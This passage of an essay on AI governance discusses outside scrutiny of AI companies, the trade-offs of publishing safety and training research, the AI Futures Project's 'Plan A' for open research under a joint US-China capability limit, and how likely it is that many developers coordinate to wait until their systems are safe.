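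Outside researchers may also need to know how the company trained the system. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recounts the limits METR faced when it assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how the answer related to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could decide which information to keep out of the report.

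For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had told them. When a wider group saw the material, they raised many points that the first group had missed. This suggests that a small team of experts can overlook a lot, though it doesn't show how much risk outside scrutiny would remove.

Soares's comparison with probability theory raises another difficulty. If a safety method can also make AI more capable, a company can't publish it without helping its rivals. A test for dangerous behaviour may be fairly safe to share, but a new way of training an AI to follow instructions could also make the AI a better product. The company would have to judge each result separately, and its commercial interests would give it a reason to call useful methods too dangerous to publish.

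The AI Futures Project also wants to limit the gap between the systems companies use internally and those they offer the public. A critic who disagrees with much of the project's plan welcomed this idea because it would help outsiders understand AI and share in its benefits. It would also make a secret intelligence explosion much harder. But a company could comply by releasing powerful systems sooner, with less time to test them. A careful company would do better to delay using a new system internally until it was ready to release it, though its rivals might not wait.

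### Publishing all AI research

Publishing all AI research would give outsiders far more than these compromises would. Kokotajlo told Lawfare how this would work in *Plan A*. Developers would train new models and do research in data centres whose activity was public. Customers' conversations with the models would run in other data centres and stay private.

Outsiders could then see whether a company was following the rules, even if they didn't know in advance what to ask. They could also notice if a regulator punished one company for something it allowed another to do. Companies would also find it harder to give a chatbot a hidden political agenda, which could influence an election if 100 million people used the chatbot.

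Cotra supports the idea, but writes in Planned Obsolescence that it would wipe out most of the value of the leading companies' intellectual property. The United States would also give up a large part of its lead over China.

Kokotajlo intends, in part, for the leader to give up its lead. He wants companies in several countries to reach the frontier, because if all the leading companies were in one country, its government could take control of them. But this would create the crowded field that Bostrom warned about. If 36 developers had the necessary methods and each independently had a 90% chance of waiting until its system was safe, the chance that they all waited would be about 2%.

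According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* would have the United States and China set a limit on AI capability and raise it together, rather than rely on each company's willingness to wait. If the limit reduced each developer's chance of going ahead too soon from 10% to 0.1%, there would be a 96% chance that all 36 complied. Publishing all research could therefore be much safer than secrecy if governments enforced such a limit. It could be more dangerous if they didn't, because even a careful leader would have no lead to use for safety work.

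Governments would also have to agree on what the limit forbids. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 toward AI that keeps learning while people use it. Such AI could be very valuable, but it would undermine the safety tests developers run before release. Researchers around the world notice the work and argue about it, American and Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to a ban.

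The critic objects that the plan has no clear procedure for settling such disputes, so powerful governments could get their way and might not choose wisely. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan would be a significant improvement on the present situation even without a formal procedure, and says it would accept a better arrangement if someone proposed one.

If the deal collapsed, governments couldn't make the published methods secret again, which would add to the danger Forethought sees in the extra chips. Kokotajlo estimated in the Lawfare interview that 100 times as much compute would make AI research about ten times as fast.

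Rodriguez and Cox report that *Plan A*'s writers see only a 5–20% chance of governments adopting it or something like it. For now, a careful company that published its training methods would be giving them to rivals that face no limits. Publishing its safety tests and what its systems can do would be much less risky.
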